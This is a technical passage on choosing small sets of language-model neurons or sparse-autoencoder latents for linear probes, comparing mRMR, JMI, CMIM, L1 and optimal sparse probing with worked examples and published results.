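Measuring both relevance and redundancy with mutual information puts them in bits, but their ranges can still differ widely. When one passage in nine is French, the label has only 0.50 bits of uncertainty, so no unit's relevance can exceed that. Two units sorted into ten equally full bins can share up to 3.32 bits, so moderate redundancy can outweigh perfect relevance. Using more bins effectively gives redundancy more weight, because it raises the maximum redundancy but not the maximum relevance. Using two or three bins per unit keeps the scores closer together, as does dividing each redundancy by the smaller of the two units' entropies.

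Binned estimates are also too high on average, since chance patterns in a finite sample look like information. For $B_1$ and $B_2$ bins and $N$ passages, the excess in bits is roughly

$$\frac{(B_1-1)(B_2-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

With 1,000 passages, the estimated relevance of a ten-bin unit to a two-class label is too high by about 0.006 bits, and the estimated redundancy of two such units by about 0.058. If the excess is the same for every candidate, the difference form still ranks them correctly, but the quotient form doesn't. True redundancies of 0.02 and 0.10 become 0.078 and 0.158, which shrinks a fivefold advantage to a twofold one. Units with fewer occupied bins have a smaller excess, so the rule slightly favours sparse latents. With 28,084 passages, the redundancy excess falls to 0.002 bits and matters much less.

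Random error remains, and the search amplifies it. Each step picks the highest of thousands of new estimated scores, which is often too high by chance. If each score has a standard error of 0.01 bits, the largest overestimate among 12,288 candidates is about 0.04 bits, twice C's 0.02 lead over D in the earlier four-neuron example. Repeating the selection on random resamples of the training passages shows which picks are stable. If the resamples differ only in which of two near-identical neurons is picked, the signal is still stable.

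### Units that several others reconstruct

Even when each pairwise estimate is accurate, their average can understate a candidate's overlap with the whole selected set, and the gap can be large when the set has many neurons. Suppose a candidate's activation is the sum of the activations of 16 selected neurons, which are independent and have equal variance. Its correlation with each neuron is 0.25, which for Gaussian activations means slightly less than 0.05 bits of redundancy. The average penalty is small, but the candidate adds nothing to a linear probe, which can compute the same sum from the 16 selected neurons.

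Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters in the Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, define redundancy with this case in mind. They were studying pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing whole neurons. By their criterion, a neuron $h_i$ is not unique if a weighted sum of other neurons reproduces its output on all inputs:

$$h_i(X) \in \text{span}\big(\{h_j(X)\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

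Checking this for every neuron during training took too much computation, so Santacroce and colleagues instead used cosine similarity between pairs, which they call a "first-order" proxy. The similarities were noisy when computed from single batches of text, so the researchers kept a running average.

The full check takes much less computation for a sparse probe, because the researcher only has to compare a candidate with the few units already selected. The researcher regresses the candidate's activation on the activations of those units and records $R^2$, the share of the candidate's variance that they explain. In the example, $R^2$ is 1 even though no single correlation exceeds 0.25. The researcher can skip a candidate with a very high $R^2$, regardless of its mRMR score.

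Another approach scores whole subsets of neurons. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) reduce each activation to its sign, which avoids choosing bins. They then search for the subset that best preserves the distinctions between the layer's full activation patterns. Their subsets predicted better than random ones of the same size, most clearly when they kept few neurons. But they worked with small networks, such as one with 30 hidden neurons, and the method ignores labels. For a French probe, it might select neurons that preserve distinctions unrelated to French.

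### How much duplication researchers have measured

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) is the source of the best-known early figure, that 85 per cent of a language model's neurons are redundant. It examined BERT and XLNet, which are small by current standards. Dalvi's team ran about 44,000 tokens of English through each model and recorded 9,984 units, the entries of the vectors between layers. They computed the correlation $\rho$ of every pair, set the distance between two units to $1-|\rho|$, and repeatedly merged the closest groups until the average distance between groups reached a cut-off. Then they trained classifiers on only one random unit from each cluster. At a cut-off of 0.7, they could drop 85 per cent of BERT's units and 92 per cent of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy on a range of language tasks.

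A distance of 0.7 corresponds to an absolute correlation of 0.3, at which two units share only 9 per cent of their variance, so these percentages don't mean that most units were copies. The reduced BERT set still had about 1,500 units, far more than a sparse probe would use.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, showed that clustering may not be necessary for sets that large. They picked neurons at random from the last layer before the output in image models. With 20 per cent of this layer in ResNet50, a linear probe came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset of ten kinds of object. The number of neurons they could discard depended heavily on the task. They could keep 90 per cent of the full accuracy after randomly discarding 90 per cent of the layer for CIFAR10, but only 20 per cent for telling apart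 102 kinds of flower. Part of the 2020 result may therefore reflect the number of units kept rather than how the team chose them. A random set of $k$ units is a useful baseline for any selector.

More recent work finds similar redundancy in text embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to summarise a text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first 8 of the 3,584 entries in embeddings from gte-Qwen2, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and classification accuracy barely fell. Keeping random entries instead gave similar results. Finding relevant documents required many more entries, and performance was about 1.5 points lower with 512. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a separate finding that removing up to half of the entries at random does little harm to either task. These embeddings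 are a special case because the models were built to summarise texts and the prompt specifies the task.

Singh and Sajjad ran yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset through two language models and counted pairs of MLP neurons with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8, using the first, middle and last blocks. Llama 2 7B had 21,644 such pairs. That is about one pair in 8,400, but each block has 11,008 neurons, so each neuron has 1.3 near-copies on average. Phi-2, a smaller model, had 907,352 pairs. Some of those may come from its many dead neurons, because correlation ignores scale and can be high between two neurons whose activations barely vary. Storing Phi-2's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut the count to 748,867, so the count also depends on the model's numerical precision.

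Zhang and Wang (2026) studied more than 600 sparse autoencoders, counting two latents as redundant if their output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent. This is a problem for top-k ranking by difference in means, which favours latents with large activations. However, 21.5 per cent of the pairs with similar output directions fired at largely separate positions, so a redundancy score based on activations would miss them.

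### Redundancy depends on the dataset

Whether two neurons duplicate each other depends partly on the text used to measure them. On a dataset of French and English passages, a neuron that fires on French and one that fires on any Romance language would be identical. On a dataset with equal numbers of passages in nine languages, four of them Romance, their correlation would be 0.40. Gurgurov and colleagues found that related languages share many neurons, so this could easily happen in practice.

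Measurements on real models vary in the same way. Santacroce and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of neurons were unique by cosine similarity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a higher share than on their other datasets. Cherilyn and Safaai compared the top 1 per cent of loss-critical neurons across encyclopedia text, web pages, code and scientific papers. On average, two of these sets shared only about 6 per cent of their combined members. That result is about importance, not duplication, but it is another reason not to assume that scores from one kind of text hold for another.

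To predict labels on one dataset, a researcher needs to measure the overlap between neurons only on that dataset. But they should call two neurons copies only if their activations agree both on that dataset and on a broad sample of text.

### Clustering first

A simpler alternative to mRMR removes duplicates before ranking. The researcher clusters units by absolute correlation on the training passages, keeps the most relevant unit from each cluster, and applies top-k ranking to those units. In the four-neuron example, A and B would form one cluster, and the ranking would select A, C and D, as mRMR did. mRMR could still select B in a later step, but this method discards it. The clusters also list each selected unit's duplicates, which a researcher needs to account for all the relevant units.

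For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* first kept only the lowest layers sufficient for the task, which left 2,304 of the 9,984 units. Clustering followed by a trained ranking reduced these to 300, and accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.9 per cent.

Clustering every neuron in a large model takes a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, which makes about 103 million pairs per layer and about 105 billion pairs across the whole model. Clustering within layers, or clustering only the 2,000 most relevant neurons, makes the computation manageable. Like mRMR, clustering compares neurons in pairs, so it doesn't detect that a neuron is redundant when several others together reconstruct it.

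The rule for merging clusters also matters. If A and B, and B and C, each have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.28. Merging by average distance can still put all three in one cluster, while complete linkage would not, because it requires every pair in a cluster to pass the cut-off.

Researchers should use the validation passages to choose both $k$ and the correlation cut-off. Zhao and colleagues tried every size up to a limit such as 50 and took the smallest one with the highest AUC. But when AUC barely changes with size, random differences can lead this rule to pick a large set. For a sparse probe, it is safer to take the smallest $k$ whose score is within one standard error of the best. For the cut-off, researchers can compare absolute correlations such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the cut-off is too low, clusters include units with distinct signals, and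 if it is too high, partial copies stay in the ranking. When two cut-offs lead to equally good predictions, the higher one is preferable because the units it groups are closer to being copies.

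## When correlated neurons add information, and the rules that allow for it

mRMR and clustering both treat a strong correlation between two neurons as a sign that a probe can do without one of them. For copies, that is right. But two neurons can be strongly correlated and still predict a concept far better together than either does alone, and a small calculation shows when this happens.

### Two neurons with Gaussian activations

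Suppose half the passages in a dataset are French. Within each class, the activations of two neurons follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The first neuron's average is higher by $a$ on French passages, and the second's is higher by $b$. A linear probe computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The average of this sum differs between the classes by $w_1a + w_2b$, and its variance within a class is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2\rho w_1w_2$. The probe is most accurate when the difference is as large as possible relative to the standard deviation, which happens when $w_1$ is proportional to $a-\rho b$ and $w_2$ to $b-\rho a$. The square of that ratio is then

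$$\text{separation}^2 = \frac{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}$$

The probe's cut-off lies halfway between the two class averages, so the probe makes a mistake when noise pushes a passage more than half the separation toward the other class. Its accuracy is therefore $\Phi(\text{separation}/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A probe that uses only the first neuron has an accuracy of $\Phi(a/2)$.

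The same formula can be written as

$$\text{separation}^2 = a^2 + \frac{(b-\rho a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The first term is what the first neuron achieves by itself, and the second is what the other neuron adds, which is zero only if $b = \rho a$.

| Second neuron | $a$ | $b$ | $\rho$ | Correlation over all passages | Accuracy of first alone | Accuracy of second alone | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
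| Copy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Noise canceller | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 69.1% | 54.0% | 90.3% |
| Independent detector | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

The copy is a slightly noisier version of the first neuron. It satisfies $b=\rho a$ exactly, so it adds nothing.

The noise canceller alone is barely better than chance, but adding it to the probe raises accuracy by 21 points. Both neurons might respond to formal language, for example, while only the first responds much to French. The probe weights them in the ratio 0.81 to −0.75, so it subtracts most of the formality signal and keeps most of the French signal. This gain depends on the shared noise. If the two neurons became uncorrelated within each class on new text, the same weights would give only 62 per cent accuracy, which is worse than the first neuron alone. Listing the noise canceller as a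 French neuron would also be misleading.

The independent detectors have unrelated noise, so combining them averages some of it out. They are correlated over the whole dataset only because both are more active on French. Clustering with a cut-off of 0.5 would put them in one group and discard one, which would lower accuracy by five points.

### Conditional redundancy

Brown and colleagues explain all three cases with one identity. The information that a candidate $X_i$ adds to the selected set $S$ is

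$$I(X_i;Y\mid S) = I(X_i;Y) - I(X_i;S) + I(X_i;S\mid Y)$$

The first two terms are relevance and redundancy. The third is conditional redundancy, the mutual information between the candidate and the selected set within each class, averaged over the classes. It has a plus sign because dependence within a class can help a probe separate signal from noise. When conditional redundancy exceeds redundancy, the candidate and the set together provide more information about the label than the sum of what each provides alone, which is called synergy or complementarity.

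For the three Gaussian cases, with the first neuron already selected, the values in bits are as follows.

| Second neuron | Relevance | Redundancy | Conditional redundancy | New information | mRMR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.147 | 1.826 | 1.679 | 0 | −1.679 |
| Noise canceller | 0.007 | 1.182 | 1.679 | 0.504 | −1.175 |
| Independent detector | 0.760 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 |

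mRMR leaves out the third term, so at the second pick its score is the new information minus the conditional redundancy. For the independent detector, the conditional redundancy is zero and the mRMR score is exactly right. For the copy, the score is far too low, but this does little harm because the copy has nothing to add. The noise canceller is the serious error. It would bring half a bit of new information, yet mRMR ranks it below a dead neuron, which scores 0. The fast version of mRMR, which uses absolute correlations for both terms, does worse still. It scores the copy −0.53 and the noise canceller −0.79, so it prefers the useless neuron to the useful one.

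Peng, Long and Ding claimed in 2005 that mRMR was equivalent to maximising the new information at each step. Brown and colleagues show that this is incorrect. mRMR leaves out conditional redundancy, which amounts to assuming that every pair of units is independent within each class.

### JMI, CIFE and CMIM

Measuring a candidate against the whole selected set takes too much data, as it does for the set objective behind mRMR. Brown and colleagues therefore replace the set with its individual members, which gives a general score:

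$$I(X_i;Y) - \beta\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j) + \gamma\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j\mid Y)$$

Several published rules differ only in $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In the table, $n$ is the number of units already selected.

| Rule | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k ranking by mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| MIFS | chosen by the user | 0 |
| mRMR | $1/n$ | 0 |
| Joint mutual information (JMI), 1999 | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
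| Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE), 2006 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM), from 2004, uses the least favourable member of the set instead of a sum or an average:

$$I(X_i;Y) - \max_{j\in S}\big[I(X_i;X_j) - I(X_i;X_j\mid Y)\big]$$

This equals the smallest amount of information that the candidate adds to any one selected unit.

At the second pick, the JMI, CIFE and CMIM scores all equal the new information in the table above, so all three rank the noise canceller above the copy. Their scores diverge as the set grows. Suppose a probe already has three independent detectors with a gap of 3. A fourth would add only about 0.01 bits, because the first three already classify more than 99 per cent of passages correctly. JMI, CMIM and mRMR all score it 0.174, which is too high, because none of them accounts for the information the three detectors carry jointly.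 CIFE subtracts the overlap three times and scores it −0.998, which is far too low.

CMIM has a different weakness, which is that it scores a candidate by the least it adds to any one neuron already in the probe. Suppose the probe contains the first neuron from the noise-cancelling case and a neuron unrelated to that pair. The noise canceller adds 0.504 bits to the first neuron but only 0.007 to the unrelated one, so CMIM gives it 0.007. JMI averages the two and gives 0.26, while CIFE still gives 0.504. *Theoretical Foundations of Forward Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (Macedo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) describes the same fault with a label that depends on whether two variables match. If one of those variables and an irrelevant variable are already in the set, CMIM gives the other matching variable the same score as pure noise.

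mRMR fails on their main counterexample, which matters here because a linear probe could solve it. $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables, and the label is 1 when $X + cZ$ is at least 0, where $c$ is about 200. The candidates are $X$, $X - 0.01Z$, a coin toss, and a variable that records only whether $X$ is positive. $X$ is selected first by a tiny margin, but a classifier using it alone is wrong 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding $X - 0.01Z$ would make the classifier perfect, because the difference between the two variables reveals $Z$. Their redundancy is 6.64 bits and their conditional redundancy is 7.64 bits, so the second variable adds one bit of information. mRMR counts only the redundancy, so it selects the coin toss instead. MIFS does too, while JMI, CIFE and CMIM choose correctly.

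The failure doesn't require a correlation this close to 1. Macedo and colleagues increased the multiplier from 0.01, adjusting $c$ each time to keep $X$ narrowly in first place. mRMR kept selecting the coin toss until the multiplier reached 2.115, where the correlation between the two variables is only 0.43. At that point, selecting the coin toss leaves an error of 32 per cent that the right choice would have removed.

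Macedo and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid mRMR and use JMI or CMIM. Brown and colleagues also recommend JMI, although they found that mRMR did well on many ordinary datasets. A constructed example shows that mRMR can fail, but not how often it does. Nobody appears to have measured how often noise-cancelling pairs occur among a language model's neurons, so the main reason to switch is that it takes little extra work.

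JMI needs one more estimate for each pair, which nearly doubles the computation. Estimating dependence separately in two classes also doubles the upward bias from binning. With ten bins per unit and 1,000 passages, a typical candidate's JMI score is therefore about 0.06 bits too high, but with 28,084 passages the excess is negligible. *FEAST*, a free toolbox from Brown's team, implements the common rules but requires discrete inputs, so a researcher has to bin the activations first.

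With few enough bins, a researcher can estimate the full conditional information directly. Brown and colleagues tried this with ten bins per feature and 6,000 handwriting examples, but after they had selected 13 features, every remaining candidate looked equally irrelevant. If each neuron is either on or off, seven selected neurons have only 128 combinations, and 28,084 passages would cover most of the common ones well. But reducing activations to on or off would erase the fine differences that noise cancelling relies on.

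### Neurons for "social security" and for athletes

The closest real examples come from the 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, whose models are small and old by current standards. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose words mean something different apart. The negative examples contained only one of the two words. On a much broader sample of text, the neurons that had classified these examples well proved to be polysemantic, also firing on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on the target. But three of them from one layer all responded to "social security" and had different other triggers, and their summed activation was higher for that phrase than for nearly every other combination of tokens.

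How mRMR would score these neurons depends on the negative examples. If each neuron perfectly separates a balanced, narrow dataset, the first supplies the whole bit of information about the label. The second then has a relevance of 1 bit and a redundancy of at least 1 bit, so its score is zero or lower, and mRMR treats it as a copy of the first. Any other rule that accounts for overlap would also give the second neuron no credit, because it adds no information about the label on that dataset.

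On broad text, the neurons behave more like the independent detectors. Suppose the target makes up 1 per cent of the examples, and each neuron fires on all of these and on a random 5 per cent of the rest. When one neuron fires, the chance that the target is present is 17 per cent. When all three fire, it is 99 per cent. After mRMR selects the first neuron, each of the others has a relevance of 0.042 bits and a redundancy of 0.012 bits, for a score of 0.030. This is positive, so mRMR would choose them over irrelevant neurons. A researcher therefore needs broad negative examples to find such a group, whichever selection rule they use.

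Gurnee's team also found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete. Only one of them fired for any given athlete, so a general "athlete" probe would have to combine them. Suppose half the people in a dataset are athletes, divided equally among four sports, and each sport has a neuron that fires on all its athletes and nobody else. Once the soccer neuron is in the set, the basketball neuron has a relevance of 0.138 bits and a redundancy of 0.026, so its mRMR score is 0.112. It adds 0.173 bits of new information, because the two neurons never fire together on an athlete, which contributes 0.061 bits of conditional redundancy. The mRMR score is therefore too low, but mRMR still selects the basketball neuron, and a second soccer neuron would score −0.406. Top-k ranking would rate the basketball neuron and the second soccer neuron equally.

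A probe that needs several neurons could therefore be detecting one signal spread over polysemantic neurons, or a concept made up of narrower concepts. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking which neurons fire together. The "social security" neurons all respond to the same phrase, while the athlete neurons fire at different times. This check fails for concepts that require several properties at once. The team found neurons for whether a person is alive and for gender, and a model could combine these with a soccer neuron to represent living female soccer players. All three would fire together on such a person, as the "social security" neurons do on their phrase.

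The balance between synergy and redundancy may also change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues found the most evidence of polysemantic groups in early layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, measured the relevance of individual neurons in small image classifiers. Relevance rose with depth on two of their three datasets, and the pattern was less clear on the third. They suggest that early neurons identify a class mainly in combination, while later ones are individually informative and more redundant. If language models follow the same pattern, ignoring conditional redundancy would harm selection more in early layers, and a redundancy penalty would be more useful in later ones.

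### Choosing the set with the probe itself

All the rules so far score units with pairwise statistics and fit the probe afterwards. Joint selection instead evaluates units by how well a probe predicts from the whole set, so it can account for noise cancellation and overlap among several units at once.

One common method fits a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which adds a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. As $\lambda$ grows, more weights become exactly zero. The researcher keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest remaining weights and fits a new probe on them without the penalty. Activations need a common scale before the first fit, because a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight and is therefore penalized much less. L1 is useful for finding a compact predictor from a large pool of neurons in one fit. It tends to keep only one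 of two nearly identical neurons, and which one it keeps can depend on small chance variations in the data.

L1 can find a noise-cancelling pair, but is biased against it. In the Gaussian example, the ideal weight for the first neuron alone is 1. The ideal weights for the pair are 8.3 and −7.7, which incur sixteen times the penalty. A $\lambda$ large enough to leave only a few neurons may therefore exclude the noise canceller.

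Elastic net penalizes the squares of the weights as well as their absolute values. Splitting one weight equally between two identical neurons leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged but halves the sum of squares, so elastic net tends to keep both neurons. This wastes places in a small probe, but it helps a researcher who wants a fuller list of the neurons that carry a concept.

Greedy forward selection adds neurons one at a time, like mRMR, but at each step it refits the probe with each remaining candidate in turn and keeps the one that most reduces the loss. Brown and colleagues prove that adding the unit with the most new information gives the largest possible increase in the likelihood of the labels. Forward selection with logistic regression applies the same idea to the information a linear probe can use. It would find the noise canceller as soon as the first neuron was in the set,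 but it can still miss a pair of neurons that are useful together if neither looks useful at the start.

Selecting eight neurons from 12,288 this way takes about 98,000 probe fits, so the method best suits small models or shortlists. A result from Macedo and colleagues can reduce the work. If the selected units completely determine a candidate's value, the researcher can drop that candidate permanently, because it will never add information. Other candidates that currently add nothing should stay in the pool, because a later selection may make them useful.

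Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of $k$ neurons and proves that no other set gives a lower loss. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly rules out groups of candidate sets, which is practical only for small $k$. For larger sets, they started with many neurons and repeatedly refitted the probe, keeping the neurons with the largest weights each time. Both methods began with a shortlist of the neurons whose class averages differed most. The proof therefore covers only sets drawn from the shortlist, which could omit a noise canceller with a gap of 0.2. Within those limits, optimal probing is the best way to tell whether an eight-neuron probe is weak because of a poor search or because of the neurons themselves.

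### Controlling false discoveries

The penalised mRMR that Naylor and colleagues published in 2025 addresses a different problem, which is how many of the selected features have no real connection to the label. For every real feature, they build a "knockoff", an artificial one that imitates the correlations among the real features but is constructed without using the labels. They then fit the penalised rule to both kinds together and compute

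$$W_i = \text{weight of feature } i - \text{weight of its knockoff}$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of strongly negative values of $W_i$ estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. For a tolerated false discovery rate $\alpha$, the method finds the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_i\le -t\}}{\#\{W_i\ge t\}}\le\alpha$$

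It then selects the features with $W_i \ge t$. On average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of these are false discoveries, if any earlier shortlisting kept all the relevant features.

This method is a poor fit for very sparse probes. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it selects either no features or at least four at the default $\alpha$ of 0.3, and either none or at least ten at 0.1. The knockoffs also require more than twice as many examples as features. The 28,084 French passages would be just enough for 12,288 neurons if none were held out, but Llama 3.1 8B would need over 900,000 passages or a shortlist of neurons made on separate data.

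The method suits a researcher who wants a longer list of candidate neurons with a known error rate. But its objective contains only relevance and redundancy, so, like ordinary mRMR, it doesn't account for noise cancelling. The theory behind its weights also doesn't allow exact copies among the features. A "false" discovery here means a feature that the rule would give zero weight with unlimited data, so a low false discovery rate doesn't show that the model uses the selected neurons.

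## Whether mRMR predicts a concept better than top-k ranking

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of mRMR against top-k ranking on a language model's neurons or on sparse-autoencoder latents. Matryoshka concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then base their final answer on them, use mRMR to choose among those concepts rather than among neurons. Top-k ranking by difference in means remains in use. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) picks latents this way but warns that the method may favour a latent with large activations over one that separates the classes better.

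The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare top-k ranking with methods that choose neurons as a set. These experiments show how much accuracy a better choice of neurons can add, but not how much of that gain mRMR would achieve.

### How much top-k ranking leaves to gain

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 concepts, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. For every model, concept and layer, they selected up to eight neurons with each method, fitted a logistic regression to them and measured its F1 score on held-out text. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds). The table shows the score for the best layer, averaged over models and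 concepts.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
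| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

The methods in the second, third and fourth rows are all forms of top-k ranking, and their results barely differ. The methods in the last two rows choose neurons jointly. Their best lead over difference in means is 0.4 points with two neurons, 1.0 with four and 1.6 with eight. They have no lead at k = 1, and mRMR couldn't have one, because it picks the same first neuron as top-k ranking with the same relevance score.

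The gain looks larger when measured in neurons. L1 and optimal sparse probing need only five neurons to match difference in means with eight. For someone who plans to study each neuron, three fewer neurons may matter more than 1.6 points of F1.

L1 is worse than top-k ranking at k = 1, probably because the neuron with the largest weight in a probe on many neurons may be useful mainly in combination with others.

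Other selectors, including mRMR, could score higher than optimal sparse probing did, because it did not always find the best set of neurons. L1, for example, overtook it from six neurons on. Gurnee's team gave the optimal method only the 50 neurons with the largest difference in means and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger sets. It also needed a strong penalty on the weights to finish quickly. The 1.6-point lead is therefore the gain from better selection in this experiment, and a better search might have gained more.

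The other methods also used a shortlist of the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest difference in means. That is half of a layer in the smallest model but only a sixteenth in the largest. Such shortlists can leave out noise cancellers and contain many near-copies, and both effects would make joint selection look closer to top-k ranking than it is.

The shortlist also affects the random baseline. Gurnee and colleagues state that they applied it in all their experiments, so the "random" neurons were apparently already among the more relevant ones. Each random score is also the best of between 6 and 32 layers. The score of 0.755 for eight random neurons is therefore higher than eight neurons chosen at random without the shortlist would achieve in a typical layer.

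Shortlists can also distort the choice of latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to control false discoveries among latents, but first keeps only the latents with the highest average absolute activation. The formula for this filter doesn't use the labels, although the paper describes it as favouring latents that are both active and discriminative. The filter would therefore keep a latent that fires strongly on all text, and might drop one that fires rarely but detects the concept perfectly.

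A mean gain of 1.6 points could come from a small improvement on every concept or from a 16-point improvement on one concept in ten. mRMR should help most when the top-ranked neurons are near-copies and lower-ranked ones carry different information. It should help little when one neuron already predicts the concept almost perfectly or when the top-ranked neurons already differ from one another.

F1 can also miss improvements. For two-word phrases such as "social security", many single neurons classify the test examples well, so F1 is high from the start. Gurnee's team therefore also measured the probe's logistic loss, which depends on how confident the probe is as well as whether it is right. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, until adding more no longer helped. Two selectors with the same F1 could have different loss curves.

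Scoring 1,024 neurons by mutual information took 32 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds per neuron. To select eight neurons, mRMR would need 7,140 more estimates of mutual information, each between a pair of neurons. At the same speed, these would take almost four minutes, over four times as long as optimal sparse probing. The version of mRMR that uses F-statistics and correlations would be far faster.

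### A greedy ranking in multilingual BERT

One of the methods in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* is closer to mRMR, because it builds its set of neurons greedily. Antverg and Belinkov worked mainly with multilingual BERT, which is older and much smaller than current models. They used the 768 entries of each word's vector at three layers to predict grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. They covered nine languages, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

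The comparison covered three rankings. The first ranked units by differences between class means, which for a two-class attribute is ordinary top-k ranking. The second ranked them by their weights in a linear probe trained on all 768 units. The third was a greedy ranking that repeatedly added the unit that most improved a classifier using the units chosen so far. This classifier modelled the activations in each class as a multivariate Gaussian.

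The Gaussian model makes greedy selection practical because one fit gives a classifier for every subset of units. With an ordinary probe, greedily choosing 50 of 768 units would take about 37,000 fits. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead proposes a probe that is trained once to work with any subset.

The greedy ranking was best for small sets and the weight-based ranking was best for large ones. Difference in means usually did worse than both. With ten units, the linear probe also did significantly better on the greedy ranking than on the ranking from its own weights or on difference in means, so the greedy ranking's advantage on small sets wasn't only due to it suiting its own classifier.

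This is the best available sign that accounting for overlap helps a small probe, but the greedy method differs from mRMR in two ways that could explain its success. It scores each set by how well the set classifies, so it can use noise cancelling, which mRMR ignores. It also chooses its first unit by classification performance, whereas difference in means ignores how widely a unit's activations vary, so some of its advantage may come from a better measure of relevance. In the Pythia experiment, difference in means and the F-statistic scored almost the same, which suggests that the choice of relevance measure matters little for MLP neurons, but this may not hold for the entries of BERT's vectors.

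Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why the greedy ranking fell behind on large sets. First, as the set grows, a greedy search skips more of the possible sets, so it is more likely to miss the best ones. Second, the Gaussian classifier underestimates how useful a unit is when its activations don't follow a bell curve. Only the first reason applies to mRMR when it uses mutual information, which assumes no particular distribution.

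They mainly warn that a good probe can make a bad ranking look good. They tested both classifiers with every ranking, its reverse, and a random order. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every proper ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best ranking. In other combinations, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian classifier. If a researcher tested mRMR with one classifier and top-k ranking with another, any difference in the results could come entirely from the classifiers.

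The Gaussian classifier also got part of its accuracy from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this with a control task, in which they gave each word a random label and trained the classifier to predict it. They define selectivity as a classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Beyond a certain number of units, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian classifier for every ranking.

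Some concepts can't be used to tell good selection methods from bad ones. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that randomly chosen neurons did well on some complex tasks, including one related to syntax. The paper attributes this to the information for such tasks being spread widely through the network. If almost any set of neurons works, mRMR's redundancy penalty can't improve prediction much.

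### L1 against single-unit ranking

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* makes a more recent comparison, though again on an old model. Paweł Blicharz and Miłosz Grunwald searched 9,216 entries of BERT's vectors for units that distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. They selected units with L1 and, separately, by each unit's own AUC. The AUC method kept every statistically significant unit with an AUC above 0.7 or, for units more active on human text, below 0.3.

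The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of units both methods chose divided by the number either chose. The last column can be approximated from the other three.

| Text generator | Chosen by L1 | Chosen by AUC | Jaccard overlap | Chosen by both (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.13 | 64 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.05 | 43 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.15 | 38 |
| LLaMA 2 | 64 | 308 | 0.14 | 45 |
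| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.10 | 15 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.19 | 17 |

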